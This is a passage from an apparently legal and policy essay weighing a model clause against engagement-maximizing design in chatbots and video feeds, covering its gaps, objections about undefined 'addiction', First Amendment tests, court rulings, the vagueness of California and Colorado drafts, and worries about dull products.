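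The clause would miss some cases. A company could stay just inside the limit, making a change that is small for each person but adds up across billions of videos. The clause would also allow the badge chatbot, because its odds are the same for everyone. To cover it, a legislature could use Colorado's clause with both kinds of unpredictability and without the intent test. A product that rewards all newcomers generously and then gradually less would also be allowed. Adding "or is new" to paragraph 1 would cover that product, with an exception for welcome offers that state when they end.

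### Objections

Medical authorities do not recognise addiction to chatbots or social media as a diagnosis, though the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Companies can therefore argue that a law against "addictive design" targets a condition nobody has defined. American courts have taken such gaps seriously. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression but not that they caused it.

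A drafter can avoid most of this dispute by leaving out the word "addictive". Consumer law often bans sales tactics without requiring proof that they make anyone ill, and British gambling rules forbid pressing customers to continue when they want to stop, whether or not they have a disorder. The model clause likewise depends on how a product treats people who are about to leave. A court that applied a demanding test would still want evidence of the harm the rule prevents, and the evidence on deployed chatbots is limited.

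Courts would apply a stricter test if the rule restricts speech because of its content. A content-neutral rule must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains, whereas a content-based one must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. A rule is content-based if officials have to examine the message to decide whether someone broke the rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that California's clause on rewards would face the stricter test.

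The courts have not settled how the First Amendment applies to software that learns. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court protected platforms' editorial choices but left open whether feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" are also protected. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the main restrictions in California's law on addictive feeds, but it blocked a provision on displaying like counts because it considered that provision content-based. The law on chatbots is even less certain. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a companion chatbot's output was protected speech.

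A ban on random badges is probably the easiest to defend, since a badge conveys very little. The model clause relies on the company's own scores partly so that an official can compare two numbers without judging what a video or reply expresses. The fallback to users' ratings is easier to challenge, because someone has to read the replies and decide how warm they are. It should be a separate provision, so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest in force.

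Several existing texts can fairly be called vague. California's draft bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". That wording could cover a chatbot that asks how the user's job interview went, since the question encourages a response. Business groups also objected that the bill's definitions covered general-purpose models. Colorado's proposed rules handle several doubtful cases by considering "a totality of the circumstances", which lets officials deal with new products but gives engineers little idea of what will be allowed. A numerical limit and a published test are clearer, though the regulator has to choose and defend the limit.

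Companies may also warn that such rules will make products monotonous. Users enjoy surprise, and a feed that showed only what they were most likely to enjoy would never uncover new interests. This is a good argument against banning uneven rewards. It is a much weaker argument against the model clause, which allows jokes, experiments and random recommendations as long as they don't depend on signs that the user is about to leave. The clause would make a product dull only if the company had been reserving the interesting parts for users who were about to leave.
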